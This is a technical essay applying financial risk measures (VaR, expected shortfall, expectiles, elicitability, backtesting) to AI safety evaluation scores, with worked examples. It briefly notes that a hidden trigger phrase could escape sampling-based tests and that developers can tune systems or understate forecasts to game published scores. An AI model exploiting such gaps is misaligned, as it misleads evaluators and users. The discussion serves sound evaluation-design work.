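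Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, restate a theorem that a weighted average of quantiles is subadditive exactly when it is spectral, meaning that worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones. Any subadditive measure in this family is therefore sensitive to the tail. VaR is not subadditive because it gives no weight to outcomes beyond its level.

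VaR's insensitivity to the tail is a defining feature of quantiles. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) studies a property called locality, which means that a measure's value stays the same when the distribution changes only away from that value. Under mild further assumptions, the only measures with this property are quantiles and a generalisation of them in which the level varies with the size of the loss.

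### Deriving expected shortfall from axioms

Many spectral measures are tail-sensitive, so choosing ES among them requires a further argument. Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, supply one. They wrote with bank regulators in mind, who had recently replaced VaR with ES as the standard measure of market risk. Their four axioms are:

- monotonicity, as before;
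- law invariance: the score depends only on the probability distribution of the loss;
- prudence: if a series of approximations converges to the true loss, their scores do not converge to something lower than the true score;
- no reward for concentration: there is some stress event such that, if two losses both take their largest values in that event, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks.

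The stress event might be a financial crisis for a bank or, for an AI system, a coordinated attack in which every kind of failure is at its worst. Under the last axiom, losses that are at their worst together get no credit for diversification.

Wang and Zitikis prove that, for losses with a finite mean, the only measures that satisfy all four axioms and assign a score of 1 to a constant loss of 1 are expected shortfall (ES) at different levels. The probability of the stress event determines the level, so an event with a probability of 5% gives ES at 95%. They do not assume subadditivity, which follows from the result.

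The axiom is stronger than comonotonic additivity because it also covers losses that share only their worst 5% of cases. VaR satisfies comonotonic additivity but not this axiom. In an example from Wang and Zitikis, two losses both equal 1 in a stress event with a probability of 5%. Otherwise, one is a random number between 0 and 1, and the other is 1 minus that number. Each has a VaR of 1 at the 95% level. Their total is 2 in the stress event and 1 otherwise, so its VaR is also 1, half the sum of the two separate VaRs. ES is 1 for each loss and 2 for the total.

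When the loss is harm, law invariance, which requires systems with the same distribution of losses to get the same score, excludes some reasonable safety scores. One example is the worst mean loss over several mixes of ordinary use and attacks. That score depends on which prompts cause the failures, and these can differ between two systems with the same distribution of losses.

Prudence is the axiom that rules out the mean. Consider a bet that wins $k$ with probability $1/k$ and otherwise pays nothing. Its mean loss is −1 for every $k$, but as $k$ grows the win becomes so unlikely that the bet converges to a loss of 0, so the mean of the approximating bets understates the risk of their limit. This example needs ever larger gains, which a safety score doesn't include because harm is never negative. On non-negative losses with a finite mean, the mean satisfies all four axioms, and so does any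 mixture of the mean and ES. For a safety score, the derivation therefore narrows the choice to a family that includes the mean, and an evaluator who wants to give the tail extra weight needs a separate requirement.

The axiom also makes sense only if scores can be added. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, note that it does not apply to ratings and rankings, where the sum of two scores has no meaning. They instead propose concentration aversion, which requires that the risk of the total not fall when two losses keep their separate distributions but come to share the stress event as their worst cases. This axiom compares two totals without adding scores, so it still holds under any relabelling that keeps the scores in the same order. They show that the measures satisfying both this axiom and law invariance are functions of the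 mean and ES. A ranking score can therefore use concentration aversion, while a score that estimates harm can use the stronger axiom.

### Agreement at every level

Neither axiom specifies which level to use, and the choice can affect which system looks safer. An evaluator can avoid choosing a level by checking whether one system has the higher ES at every level. Wang and Zitikis note that this condition is equivalent to second-order stochastic dominance, which economists use to describe choices on which all risk-averse people agree. First-order dominance is the stricter condition that one system has the higher VaR at every level.

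Models A and B have the same ES at every level up to 90%, including level 0, where ES is the mean. Above 90%, B's ES is higher. Model A is therefore safer in the second-order sense, and it is at least as safe as B under any spectral measure, because spectral measures are weighted averages of ES at different levels. Neither model dominates the other in the first-order sense, because VaR is higher for A at 95% and higher for B at 99.95%.

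Often neither model dominates the other. If B's failure rate fell by half, to 0.05%, its ES would be lower than A's at levels below 95% and higher at levels above it. The two models that Abhishek and colleagues compared are a real example, since their order by the mean is the reverse of their order by ES. An evaluator who still wants a ranking has to decide how much the tail should count.

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) applied dominance to language models, most of which have since been replaced by newer ones. They combined eight automatic metrics into one score per response, where higher is better, and compared the models' score distributions on 5,000 samples. Curves of tail averages separated the models better than quantile curves, which gave no clear order. Flan-T5 came close to last in every dominance ranking but sixth by mean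 win rate, a common benchmark statistic based on how often a model beats the others.

Nitsure and colleagues rank models whose curves cross by measuring how badly dominance fails. They take the squared gaps between two models' cumulative tail curves and calculate what share of the total lies where the supposedly better model is worse. With two models, the one with the smaller share wins. This rule ranks the improved model B ahead of model A, with a share of under 2%. B's mean is half of A's, which affects most of the curve, while its much worse tail occupies a small part of it. The method always produces a ranking, but it does so by giving the tail a particular weight, which is small here.

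Their significance tests also assume that scores are spread smoothly over a bounded range. Safety tests normally produce many exact zeros, which violate this assumption.

### When grades are only ordered

Like the mean, ES at any level needs numbers for severity, but a grader may only be able to say that one failure is worse than another. Suppose model D has serious failures in 4% of conversations, model E has catastrophic failures in 1%, and neither has any other failures. Two evaluators agree on every grade but assign different numbers to the grades.

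| Scale (minor, serious, catastrophic) | Mean, D | Mean, E | ES at 95%, D | ES at 95%, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 0.4 | 1 | 8 | 20 |

Relabelling the grades reverses the ranking of models D and E on both measures. Their ranking by VaR depends on the level chosen, but not on the numbers given to the grades. At 99%, VaR is "serious" for D and "no failure" for E. At 99.5%, it is "serious" for D and "catastrophic" for E.

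Quantiles are essentially the only measures that behave this way. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, uses an axiom called ordinal covariance. If an evaluator relabels every outcome with a strictly increasing continuous function $\varphi$, the score must change by the same function:

$$\rho(\varphi(L)) = \varphi(\rho(L))$$

Chambers shows that quantiles are the only measures that satisfy this axiom together with a continuity condition and monotonicity with respect to first-order dominance. In *One axiom to rule them all*, Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022) characterise quantiles with a single axiom, among measures that depend only on the distribution. They require the equation to hold for every continuous function that never decreases, including those that merge neighbouring grades. Monotonicity then follows from the axiom.

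The core of their proof uses a loss $U$ that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and has score $p$. Relabelling $U$ can produce any bounded loss $L = \varphi(U)$ whose quantiles vary continuously. The axiom then gives $\rho(L) = \varphi(p)$, which is the $p$-quantile of $L$, so the score of $U$ determines the score of every such loss. The harder part of the proof extends the result to distributions with jumps, which include any distribution over a few grades.

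This creates a conflict for safety scores, because the measures that suit ordered grades are quantiles, and quantiles below the 100% level ignore how bad the outcomes beyond them are. They can also break subadditivity, as VaR did with two failure channels. The maximum, which is the quantile at the 100% level, is coherent, but it gives the same score to a system that fails catastrophically once in a billion conversations and one that does so once in ten.

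One partial solution is to report the rate of failures at or above a given grade. The theorems do not cover this rate because they apply to scores that are themselves levels of harm. The rate of catastrophic failures is 0 for D and 1% for E on any scale, and it depends on how often the worst grade occurs. But it leaves out all lower grades, so a developer would have to publish one rate for each grade instead of a single score.

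An evaluator may also know roughly how much worse one grade is than another without knowing exact numbers. The mean and ES at 95% both rank E as riskier if a catastrophic failure is more than four times as bad as a serious one. Many people who could not defend a ratio of exactly 10 would accept that the ratio is more than 4. Publishing the ratio at which a ranking reverses lets readers compare that ratio with their own judgement.

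### Losses with an infinite mean

Even with a numerical scale, ES works only if the average loss is finite. Some losses fit a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-k}$. If $k$ is below 1, very large losses are common enough to make the mean infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect published estimates of $k$:

- 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents;
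- 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear power accidents;
- 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes;
- below 1 for deaths in pandemics.

Some of the harms that worry AI developers, such as cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, fall into the categories these estimates cover, although the estimates do not come from AI incidents.

If a system's losses have an infinite mean, Expected Shortfall (ES) is infinite at every level, so it cannot distinguish between such systems. Chen and Wang add that the same is true of convex risk measures in general. Wang and Zitikis prove that if their four axioms must also cover these losses, the only finite-valued measure that satisfies them gives every loss a score of 0.

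VaR remains finite, but pooling independent losses can raise it above the sum of their separate VaRs. If a loss exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-1/2}$ for every $x$ above 1, its VaR at 95% is 400. The total of two such independent losses exceeds $t$ with probability $2\sqrt{t-1}/t$, so its VaR at 95% is about 1,599, almost twice the sum of the separate figures. A developer who split one system's exposure equally between two independent systems would raise VaR from 400 to about 800.

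*Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) traces such effects to a 1965 result by Fama. Ibragimov showed in 2005 that diversification makes certain infinite-mean losses larger in the sense of first-order dominance. Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved the same for Pareto losses, the standard power-law model, in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022). A weighted average of independent Pareto losses with infinite mean is more likely to exceed any given threshold than a single such loss. The average therefore has a higher VaR at every level, whereas the result in the failure-channel example depended on the level chosen. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) notes that first-order dominance is arguably the strongest form of comparison, because anyone who prefers a smaller loss to a larger one will prefer not to diversify.

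Chen and Wang accept that no real harm is infinite, but they warn that capping the losses can give varying or misleading results. In the example above, a cap of 1 million gives an ES at 95% of 39,600, and a cap of 100 million gives 399,600. VaR is 400 with either cap. The size of the ES comes mainly from the cap, which few evaluators could justify to within a factor of 100. A severity scale with a highest grade works like a cap, so the number assigned to "catastrophic" can determine most of the score.

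### Sensitivity to a single result

Tail sensitivity conflicts with robustness, as Emmer and colleagues report. Cont and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives at the French bank Société Générale. VaR and ES at 99% were close, at 8.9 and 9.3 million dollars. Adding one more scenario could change VaR only by a limited amount, however large the new loss was, while the change in ES grew in proportion to the new loss.

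They also prove that the conflict is general. A weighted average of quantiles is robust in their sense only if it gives no weight to the most extreme levels, and it is subadditive only if it never gives less weight to a worse outcome. A measure that met both conditions would have to give zero weight to every level, which no weighted average can do.

As a compromise, Cont and colleagues suggest averaging the quantiles over a range that excludes the extreme, such as 95% to 99.9%. This measure is robust but not subadditive, and it gives 0 for model B because all of B's losses lie above the 99.9% level. An evaluator who used it to guard against grading errors would also discard the failures the score was meant to capture.

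Robustness depends on the estimation method as well as the measure. When Cont and colleagues estimated VaR by fitting a normal distribution instead of reading it directly from the data, its sensitivity to a new loss grew with the square of that loss, making it less robust than ES read directly from the data. An evaluator who chooses VaR for its stability can lose that stability by fitting a distribution to the results.

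The comparison changes again if somebody uses the measure as a target. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* finds that, in many simple problems, minimising VaR generally produces solutions that are not robust, while minimising ES generally produces robust ones. Suppose a developer adjusts a system until it causes a loss of 100 in 4.9% of conversations. At the 95% level, VaR is then 0 and ES is 98. If the true failure rate turns out to be 5.1%, both are 100. Developers have an incentive to optimise a published score, so robustness under optimisation probably matters more for safety than stability under one extra observation.

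Evaluators can also guard against grading errors more directly. A severe failure in a safety test usually comes with a transcript, which a person can read before the result enters the score. Checking a handful of transcripts takes little effort, and it keeps the real failures that a robust measure would remove.

### Failures that the test misses

A test of 900 randomly chosen conversations has about a 41% chance ($0.999^{900}$) of missing model B's failure. Every measure calculated directly from the results is then 0, including the maximum. Each failure in the sample adds 2.2 to the estimate of ES at 95%, whose true value is 2, so the estimate is about right only if the sample contains exactly one failure, which has about a 37% chance of happening.

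A larger test is more likely to catch one of B's failures, but it takes about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An evaluator can also publish an upper bound. With no failures in 900 conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit for the failure rate is about 0.33%. If a failure would cause a loss of 100, ES at 95% could be as high as 6.6. The evaluator needs another source for the figure of 100, because a test with no failures doesn't show how bad a failure would be.

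Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information out of each prompt. They call the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, and they forecast the highest values in a large deployment from those in a small test. The steps are:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ for each test prompt, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers.
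2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each one. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that this relationship is often nearly linear in the tail.
4. Extend the line to the share $1/n$, which gives a forecast for the most dangerous of $n$ prompts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 log scale, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average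 absolute error was below 0.02.

The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The method gave underestimates 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a lognormal curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten, did so 72% of the time. This suggests that typical prompts in a test are a poor guide to the worst ones.

The experiments also show that a deployment can be dangerous without any especially dangerous prompt. The chance that at least one of $n$ answers is harmful is

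$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

and this can approach 1 even if every $p_i$ is small. A developer who checks only whether some prompt reliably breaks the model will miss this risk.

Extrapolation requires assumptions that a plain test does not. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, which excludes attackers who adapt to the model. Most of their experiments measure the probability of a specific harmful sentence, although a smaller experiment with repeated sampling also gave fairly accurate forecasts. They checked deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, but real deployments can be much larger.

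The method also needs near misses to extrapolate from. If model B has a 0.1% chance of failing on every prompt, sampling 100 answers to each of 900 prompts will produce about 90 failures. But B would have the same failure rate if it always failed on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest. Even with 100 answers per prompt, the test would then find no failures unless it included one of the dangerous prompts, and there is a 41% chance that it would include none. A hidden trigger phrase that switches on harmful behaviour could produce this pattern.

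## Theory: elicitability, or whether a score can be checked and compared

A score that estimates harm is a forecast. After deployment, evaluators can observe losses but not the true mean or expected shortfall (ES), and an accurate forecast of 0.1 may precede a long run of zeros. To judge which of two forecasts was better, they therefore need a rule for comparing each forecast with the losses. A fair rule exists for some risk measures, which theorists call elicitable.

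### Penalties for wrong forecasts

A scoring function $S(x, y)$ gives the penalty for a forecast $x$ when the loss turns out to be $y$. The evaluator averages each forecaster's penalties over many periods and prefers the lower average. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a scoring function strictly consistent for a risk measure $\rho$ if the true value alone has the lowest expected penalty:

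$$E[S(\rho(L), L)] < E[S(x, L)] \quad \text{for every } x \neq \rho(L)$$

This must hold for every distribution of $L$ in some stated class. A risk measure is elicitable for that class if at least one strictly consistent scoring function exists. Three of the five measures introduced earlier have well-known penalties:

| Measure | Penalty if the forecast is too low by $d$ | Penalty if it is too high by $d$ |
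|---|---|---|
| Mean | $d^2$ | $d^2$ |
| VaR at level $\alpha$ | $\alpha d$ | $(1-\alpha) d$ |
| Expectile at level $\tau$ | $\tau d^2$ | $(1-\tau) d^2$ |

For the mean, the expected penalty equals the variance of the loss plus $(x - E[L])^2$, so it is lowest at $x = E[L]$. For value at risk (VaR) at 95%, raising the forecast slightly increases the penalty by 0.05 per unit when the loss is below the forecast and reduces it by 0.95 per unit when the loss is above. The expected penalty therefore stops falling once the loss is at or below the forecast with probability 95%, which is the definition of VaR. For the expectile, setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives the equation that defined it.

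The penalty used to score a forecast has to match the risk measure being forecast. Model B, which causes a loss of 100 in 0.1% of conversations, has a mean loss of 0.1. If an evaluator scores forecasts of that mean by absolute error, a forecast of 0.1 has an expected penalty of about 0.2 and a forecast of 0 has one of 0.1. A developer who predicts no harm would score better than one who reports the true mean, because the median minimizes expected absolute error and B's median loss is 0.

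Gneiting found the same kind of reversal in a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process behind the price and reported its true mean each day, an "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The informed forecaster scored best under squared error, the pessimist scored slightly better than the others under absolute error, and the optimist scored best under relative error (the error divided by the forecast). Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a forecast should either name the measure they want or disclose the penalty in advance.

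Naming the measure still leaves a choice, since many penalties are consistent for the same one. For the mean, Gneiting presents a whole family of them, one for each strictly convex curve $\phi$. The penalty is the height of the curve at the actual loss $y$ above the tangent drawn at the forecast $x$:

$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \bigl[\phi(x) + (y-x)\,\phi'(x)\bigr]$$

Squared error is the case $\phi(x) = x^2$. It fails for losses with a finite mean but infinite variance, because every forecast then has an infinite expected penalty. Other choices of $\phi$ still work for these losses.

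Every consistent penalty ranks the true value best, but two such penalties can rank a pair of wrong forecasts differently. Suppose one forecaster puts model B's mean loss at 0.02 and another at 0.25. Squared error ranks 0.02 as better because it is closer to the true mean of 0.1. The penalty $y/x + \log x$, which comes from $\phi(x) = -\log x$ and is also consistent for the mean, ranks 0.25 as better because 0.02 is too low by a factor of 5, while 0.25 is too high by a factor of 2.5. Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, report that Ehm and colleagues almost never found a real forecast that was ahead under every consistent penalty. An evaluator who picks the penalty after seeing the results can therefore often choose which forecaster wins.

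### Honest reporting

Elicitability also affects what forecasters report. If a forecaster's reward depends only on a strictly consistent penalty, their best strategy is to report the value they believe is correct. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* gives this as the reason for requiring elicitability when several forecasters compete.

AI developers also benefit from publishing a low score, which attracts customers and may satisfy a regulator. Suppose a developer pays a penalty of $k(x-L)^2$ and gains $b$ for each unit by which it lowers its published forecast $x$. Its best forecast is then $E[L] - b/(2k)$, which is below the harm it actually expects. The penalty limits the understatement, but honesty is optimal only if $b$ is zero. An independent evaluator with no stake in the score comes closer to meeting the theory's conditions.

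Any one-to-one function of an elicitable measure is also elicitable, so a developer can publish the measure's logarithm or rescale it. Ratios of two means are elicitable too, which is useful when exposure varies. If $H$ is the harm in a week and $N$ the number of agent hours, the penalty $N(x - H/N)^2$ elicits $E[H]/E[N]$, the expected harm per hour of use. Averaging the weekly rates without the weight $N$ would count a week with few agent hours as much as a week with many.

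### Why expected shortfall fails

Osband showed in 1985 that every elicitable measure has convex level sets. This means that if two distributions have the same value of the measure, every mixture of them has that value too. ES does not meet this condition.

Let $F$ be a sure loss of 2, and let $G$ be a loss of 1 with probability 0.75 and 3 with probability 0.25. ES at 50% is the average of the worst half of cases. For $F$ it is 2. The worst half of $G$ consists of equal parts of 3 and 1, so its ES is also 2. Now let a fair coin decide between $F$ and $G$. The loss is 1 with probability 0.375, 2 with probability 0.5 and 3 with probability 0.125, and the average of the worst half is

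$$\frac{0.125 \times 3 + 0.375 \times 2}{0.5} = 2.25$$

No penalty can be strictly consistent for ES. If one were, a forecast of 2 would have a lower expected penalty than 2.25 under both $F$ and $G$. The expected penalty under the mixture is the average of those under $F$ and $G$, so 2 would also have the lower expected penalty there. But the true ES of the mixture is 2.25, so strict consistency requires 2.25 to have the lowest expected penalty.

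Gneiting constructs similar pairs for ES at any level, and they are easy to find among safety losses. Model A causes a loss of 1 in 10% of conversations, so its ES at the 95% level is 1. A version of model B that causes a loss of 100 in 0.05% of conversations has the same ES. If a service uses each model in half of its weeks, ES over all its conversations is about 1.5. A forecaster who knows which model is running should say 1 every week, and one who does not know should say 1.5. But under any penalty that rewards the informed forecaster for saying 1, the uninformed forecaster would also do better by saying 1, even though they believe the figure is 1.5.

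Whether expected shortfall (ES) is elicitable depends on which loss distributions are allowed. If a system is harmless in at least 95% of cases, the worst 5% contain all of its losses, and ES at 95% is exactly 20 times the mean. ES is elicitable for such systems because it is a one-to-one function of the mean. Many systems meet this condition when the loss is the harm from one conversation, but fewer do when it is the total harm from a week of heavy use, because some harm may occur in most weeks.

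Convex level sets are necessary for elicitability but not sufficient. The maximum has convex level sets, since any mixture of two losses with the same maximum also has that maximum, but *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) proves that it is not elicitable. Suppose a loss is 100 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. For every positive $p$ the maximum is 100, so a forecast of 100 must have a lower expected penalty than a forecast of 0. As $p$ shrinks to zero, the expected penalties approach their values at $p = 0$, so the forecast of 100 must do at least as well there too. This is a contradiction, because the maximum at $p = 0$ is 0 and the forecast of 0 must therefore have a strictly lower penalty.

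### The only coherent measures that are elicitable

Ziegel's main theorem is that the only elicitable law-invariant coherent risk measures are expectiles at levels of one half and above. The expectile at one half is the mean. The mean is also the only elicitable spectral measure, meaning a weighted average of outcomes that gives worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. A mixture of the mean and ES is spectral too, so it is not elicitable.

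The proof uses losses that have only two possible values. For such a loss, a law-invariant coherent measure is a weighted average of the two values, with weights that depend only on their probabilities. If the measure also has convex level sets, the weights must be the probabilities obtained by multiplying the odds of the worse outcome by a constant. For the expectile at 95%, the constant is $0.95/0.05 = 19$. Model B's odds of failure are 1 to 999, which become 19 to 999, or a probability of about 1.87%. Multiplying by the loss of 100 gives the expectile of 1.87 found earlier.

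The worst mean loss over several mixes of ordinary use and attacks is coherent but not law-invariant, so the theorem does not cover it. A more basic obstacle is that deployment produces outcomes under only one mix, so an evaluator would have to run the system under each mix and score a separate forecast of the mean loss for each.

Bellini and Bignozzi did not require coherence. As Nolde and Ziegel summarise their result, under weak regularity conditions every elicitable measure that satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance is a shortfall risk measure. A shortfall risk measure is the smallest amount $m$ for which $E[\ell(L - m)]$ stays within a fixed limit, where $\ell$ is an increasing function. VaR and expectiles have this form, but ES does not, despite its similar name.

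The entropic risk measure, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log E[e^{\beta L}]$, is elicitable and convex but not positively homogeneous. It is also very sensitive to the tail. With $\beta = 0.05$, it gives about 0.10 for model A and 2.75 for model B, but doubling every loss of model B raises its score to about 63. Few evaluators know the size of a severe harm to within a factor of two, so this measure would be hard to use for AI systems.

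### Scoring VaR and ES as a pair

A measure that is not elicitable alone may be elicitable when the forecaster reports a second figure with it. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) gives the example of the variance, which is not elicitable alone but, together with the mean, carries the same information as the means of $L$ and $L^2$, which are both elicitable. Frongillo and Kash conjectured that jointly elicitable figures can always be rewritten in this way, as figures that are each elicitable alone. In *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015), Fissler and Ziegel refuted the conjecture by proving that VaR and ES at the same level are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions that include a unique quantile.

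Their theorem supplies a whole family of penalties. Written for losses, and for cases where ES is positive, one of them is

$$S(v, e, y) = \frac{1}{e}\left(v + \frac{\max(y - v, 0)}{1-\alpha}\right) + \log e - 1$$

where $v$ is the forecast of VaR, $e$ the forecast of ES and $y$ the loss that occurs. A short argument shows why it works:

1. The expected value of the bracket depends on $v$ but not on $e$. It is lowest when $v$ is the true VaR, and its value there is the true ES.
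2. If the bracket has expected value $M$, the expected penalty is $M/e + \log e - 1$. This is lowest at $e = M$, where it equals $\log M$.
3. The lowest possible expected penalty is therefore the logarithm of the true ES, and only the true pair achieves it.

For model B at the 95% level, VaR is 0 and ES is 2. If the VaR forecast is correct, an ES forecast of 2 has an expected penalty of 0.69. Halving the ES forecast to 1 raises the penalty to 1.00, while doubling it to 4 raises the penalty to 0.89. The penalty is larger for an underestimate than for an overestimate by the same factor, which suits a safety score.

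These are expected penalties, so the wrong forecaster can still have the lower total over a short record. The forecast of 1 has the lower penalty in any conversation without a failure. Model B has about a 37% chance of never failing in 1,000 conversations, and in that case the forecaster who halved the true figure ends up with the lower total.

The theorem extends to weighted averages of ES at finitely many levels, including the mean, if the forecaster also reports the corresponding quantiles. A mixture of the mean and ES can therefore be scored this way. Fissler and Ziegel believe that a measure that gives weight to the maximum cannot be scored, however many extra figures the forecaster reports.

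### The dispute over backtesting

A backtest statistically compares risk forecasts with what then happened. Gneiting wrote that without a consistent penalty "it remains unclear how one might assess and compare CVaR forecasts" (CVaR is another name for ES). He suggested that this might explain why there was so little research on evaluating such forecasts. Bank regulators were considering a move from VaR to ES at the time, and some people took the result to mean that nobody could backtest ES at all.

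Acerbi and Székely replied in 2014 that elicitability matters for comparing forecasting methods but is irrelevant to testing a single one. Emmer and colleagues report this argument and list several workable tests of ES. One of these, already well established, was proposed by McNeil and Frey in 2000 and checks whether losses beyond VaR average out to the forecast ES. Ziegel had also drawn the distinction. She wrote that her result did not rule out backtests of a given procedure, but that nobody should use the test statistics from those backtests to rank procedures.

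Nolde and Ziegel name the two tasks. A traditional backtest asks whether one set of forecasts is correct, and a comparative backtest asks which of two sets is better. The traditional kind needs only a quantity whose expected value is zero when the forecasts are right. For ES that quantity is

$$v + \frac{\max(y-v,0)}{1-\alpha} - e$$

which is the bracket from the joint penalty minus the forecast ES. It contains $v$, so even a test of one ES forecast needs a VaR forecast too. An error in $v$ can only raise the expected value of the bracket. It may make a correct ES forecast look too low, but on average it cannot hide an underestimate.

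Passing a traditional backtest is weak evidence that a forecast is good. In *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) simulated returns whose mean changed every day. One forecasting method used the current mean, and the other issued the same figures every day. The constant figures were correct for the long-run distribution, so traditional tests tended to accept them even though the first method was much better. A comparative test using the joint penalty could distinguish the two methods.

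The same could happen with an AI service that attackers target in some weeks and leave alone in others. A developer who publishes one constant risk figure may pass a traditional test year after year, and only a comparison would reveal that a figure that tracks the attacks gives users far more useful warnings. Fissler and colleagues add that a comparative test can reverse the burden of proof by requiring a bank to show that its own model beats a standard one, much as a drug company must show that a new medicine works. A regulator could ask the same of a developer who prefers to use their own risk model.

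Acerbi and Székely were therefore right about testing, and Gneiting's concern about comparison was justified for ES reported alone. The joint result largely removes that concern but requires publishing one more figure alongside ES.

Emmer and colleagues propose other ways round the problem, which suit safety losses less well. One is to approximate ES by the average of four quantiles and test each of them. For ES at 95%, these are the 95%, 96.25%, 97.5% and 98.75% quantiles. All four are 0 for model B, so the approximation gives 0 when the true ES is 2. They also recommend that a person inspect the most extreme observations, and for a system like B only that inspection could reveal the losses. Another option is to forecast VaR, treat it as fixed, and then score ES as an ordinary mean of the losses beyond it. They acknowledge that this may not select the best overall forecasting method.

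Forecasters can also publish the entire distribution of the loss. Ziegel suggests this because some penalties for forecasts of whole distributions make honest reporting optimal, and anyone can calculate ES or any other measure from the published distribution. This requires more of the developer, who must commit to a probability for every level of harm.

### Expectiles or expected shortfall for a safety score

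Elicitability matters little for a score that only ranks systems on a fixed test. The evaluator has all the results and calculates the score directly, so there is no forecast to check. The choice between expectiles and ES matters when a developer estimates future harm and someone wants to hold the developer to that estimate.

Expectiles have an advantage because a single published figure is both coherent and open to comparison. But they give some credit for diversification even when failures always rise and fall together, which is a serious defect for products that share one underlying model.

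Expectiles are also hard to explain. A newspaper could describe ES at 95% over weekly losses as the average harm in the worst 5% of weeks. The expectile at 95% is the level of harm at which the expected excess above it is one nineteenth of the expected shortfall below it. Describing it in terms of odds is easier to follow, but works only for losses with two possible values. Emmer and colleagues also find expectiles less intuitive than VaR or ES. They recommend ES for general use, though they concede that it takes more data to validate than VaR.

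Choosing a level for an expectile is even harder. Nolde and Ziegel use 0.99855 because, for a standard normal distribution, the result is close to VaR at 99% and ES at 97.5%. At this level, a loss above the expectile counts about 689 times as much as one equally far below it, a ratio that few regulators could justify directly. The similarity also doesn't hold for safety losses. For model B, VaR at 99% is 0, ES at 97.5% is 4 and the expectile is about 41.

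For harm per conversation in a system that rarely fails, the choice between ES and the expectile makes less difference than the theory suggests. ES at 95% is then 20 times the mean, and the expectile at 95% is close to 19 times the mean if all failures are equally bad, so a developer might as well publish the mean, which is elicitable and easier to understand. For total harm over longer periods, the measures diverge, and ES published together with VaR is the better choice. Developers can explain both figures in a sentence, evaluators can score them as a pair, and products that fail together get no false credit for diversification.

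## Theory: combining tests and harms of different kinds

The risk measures discussed so far start from a single loss for each use or period of use of a system. But a safety evaluation usually produces separate results for harms such as privacy breaches, financial loss and dangerous advice, often in different units. The coherence axioms for a single loss don't cover how to combine these results into one score.

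### What a weight asserts

Suppose an agent working for a company could leak $X_1$ customer records, lose $X_2$ dollars and cause $X_3$ deaths. The simplest way to combine these harms is a weighted sum:

$$L = w_1 X_1 + w_2 X_2 + w_3 X_3$$

An evaluator who assigns weights of 1 to a leaked record, 0.1 to a dollar lost and 1,000,000 to a death is claiming that one death is as bad as a million leaked records or ten million dollars in losses. Leaving a harm out amounts to claiming that it doesn't matter. Nagaraj and Lee object that fixing such exchange rates only hides a value judgement inside a constant.

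Their objection is strongest when nobody publishes the weights. Government agencies that weigh the benefits of safety rules against their costs publish the money value they put on preventing a death, so critics can dispute it. But agencies apply this value to small reductions in risk across many people, so it may not suit a single event that kills thousands.

A plain average of failure rates on privacy and on lethal advice treats one percentage point on either test as equally bad, although the shared percentage scale doesn't make the harms comparable. The average also makes the ranking depend on how difficult the tests are. If models' failure rates range from 10% to 80% on a hard privacy test and from 0% to 1% on an easy test of lethal advice, the privacy test determines almost the entire ranking.

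An evaluator may be able to defend a range of weights but not exact ones. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (Almen and Dentcheva, 2025) describes a construction that suits this situation. For each case, the evaluator uses whichever permitted weights give the highest total, then applies a risk measure to the totals. If each of two harms may get between 30% and 70% of the weight, a case with losses of 10 and 2 counts as $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 2 = 7.6$, and so does a case with losses of 2 and 10. The combined score is coherent if the risk measure is, but the losses must still be in comparable units.

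### Whether a good result can offset a bad one

Suppose an evaluator tests two systems for three kinds of harm. System F fails in 10% of cases for each kind. System G fails in 1% of cases for two kinds and in 28% for the third.

| Formula | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of failure rates | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of failure rates | 10% | 3.0% |
| Geometric mean of safe rates (higher is safer) | 90% | 89.0% |
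| Maximum failure rate | 10% | 28% |
| Share of cases with any failure, if failures are independent | 27.1% | 29.4% |

Under the arithmetic mean, a good result offsets a bad one point for point, so G's two low rates fully make up for its high one.

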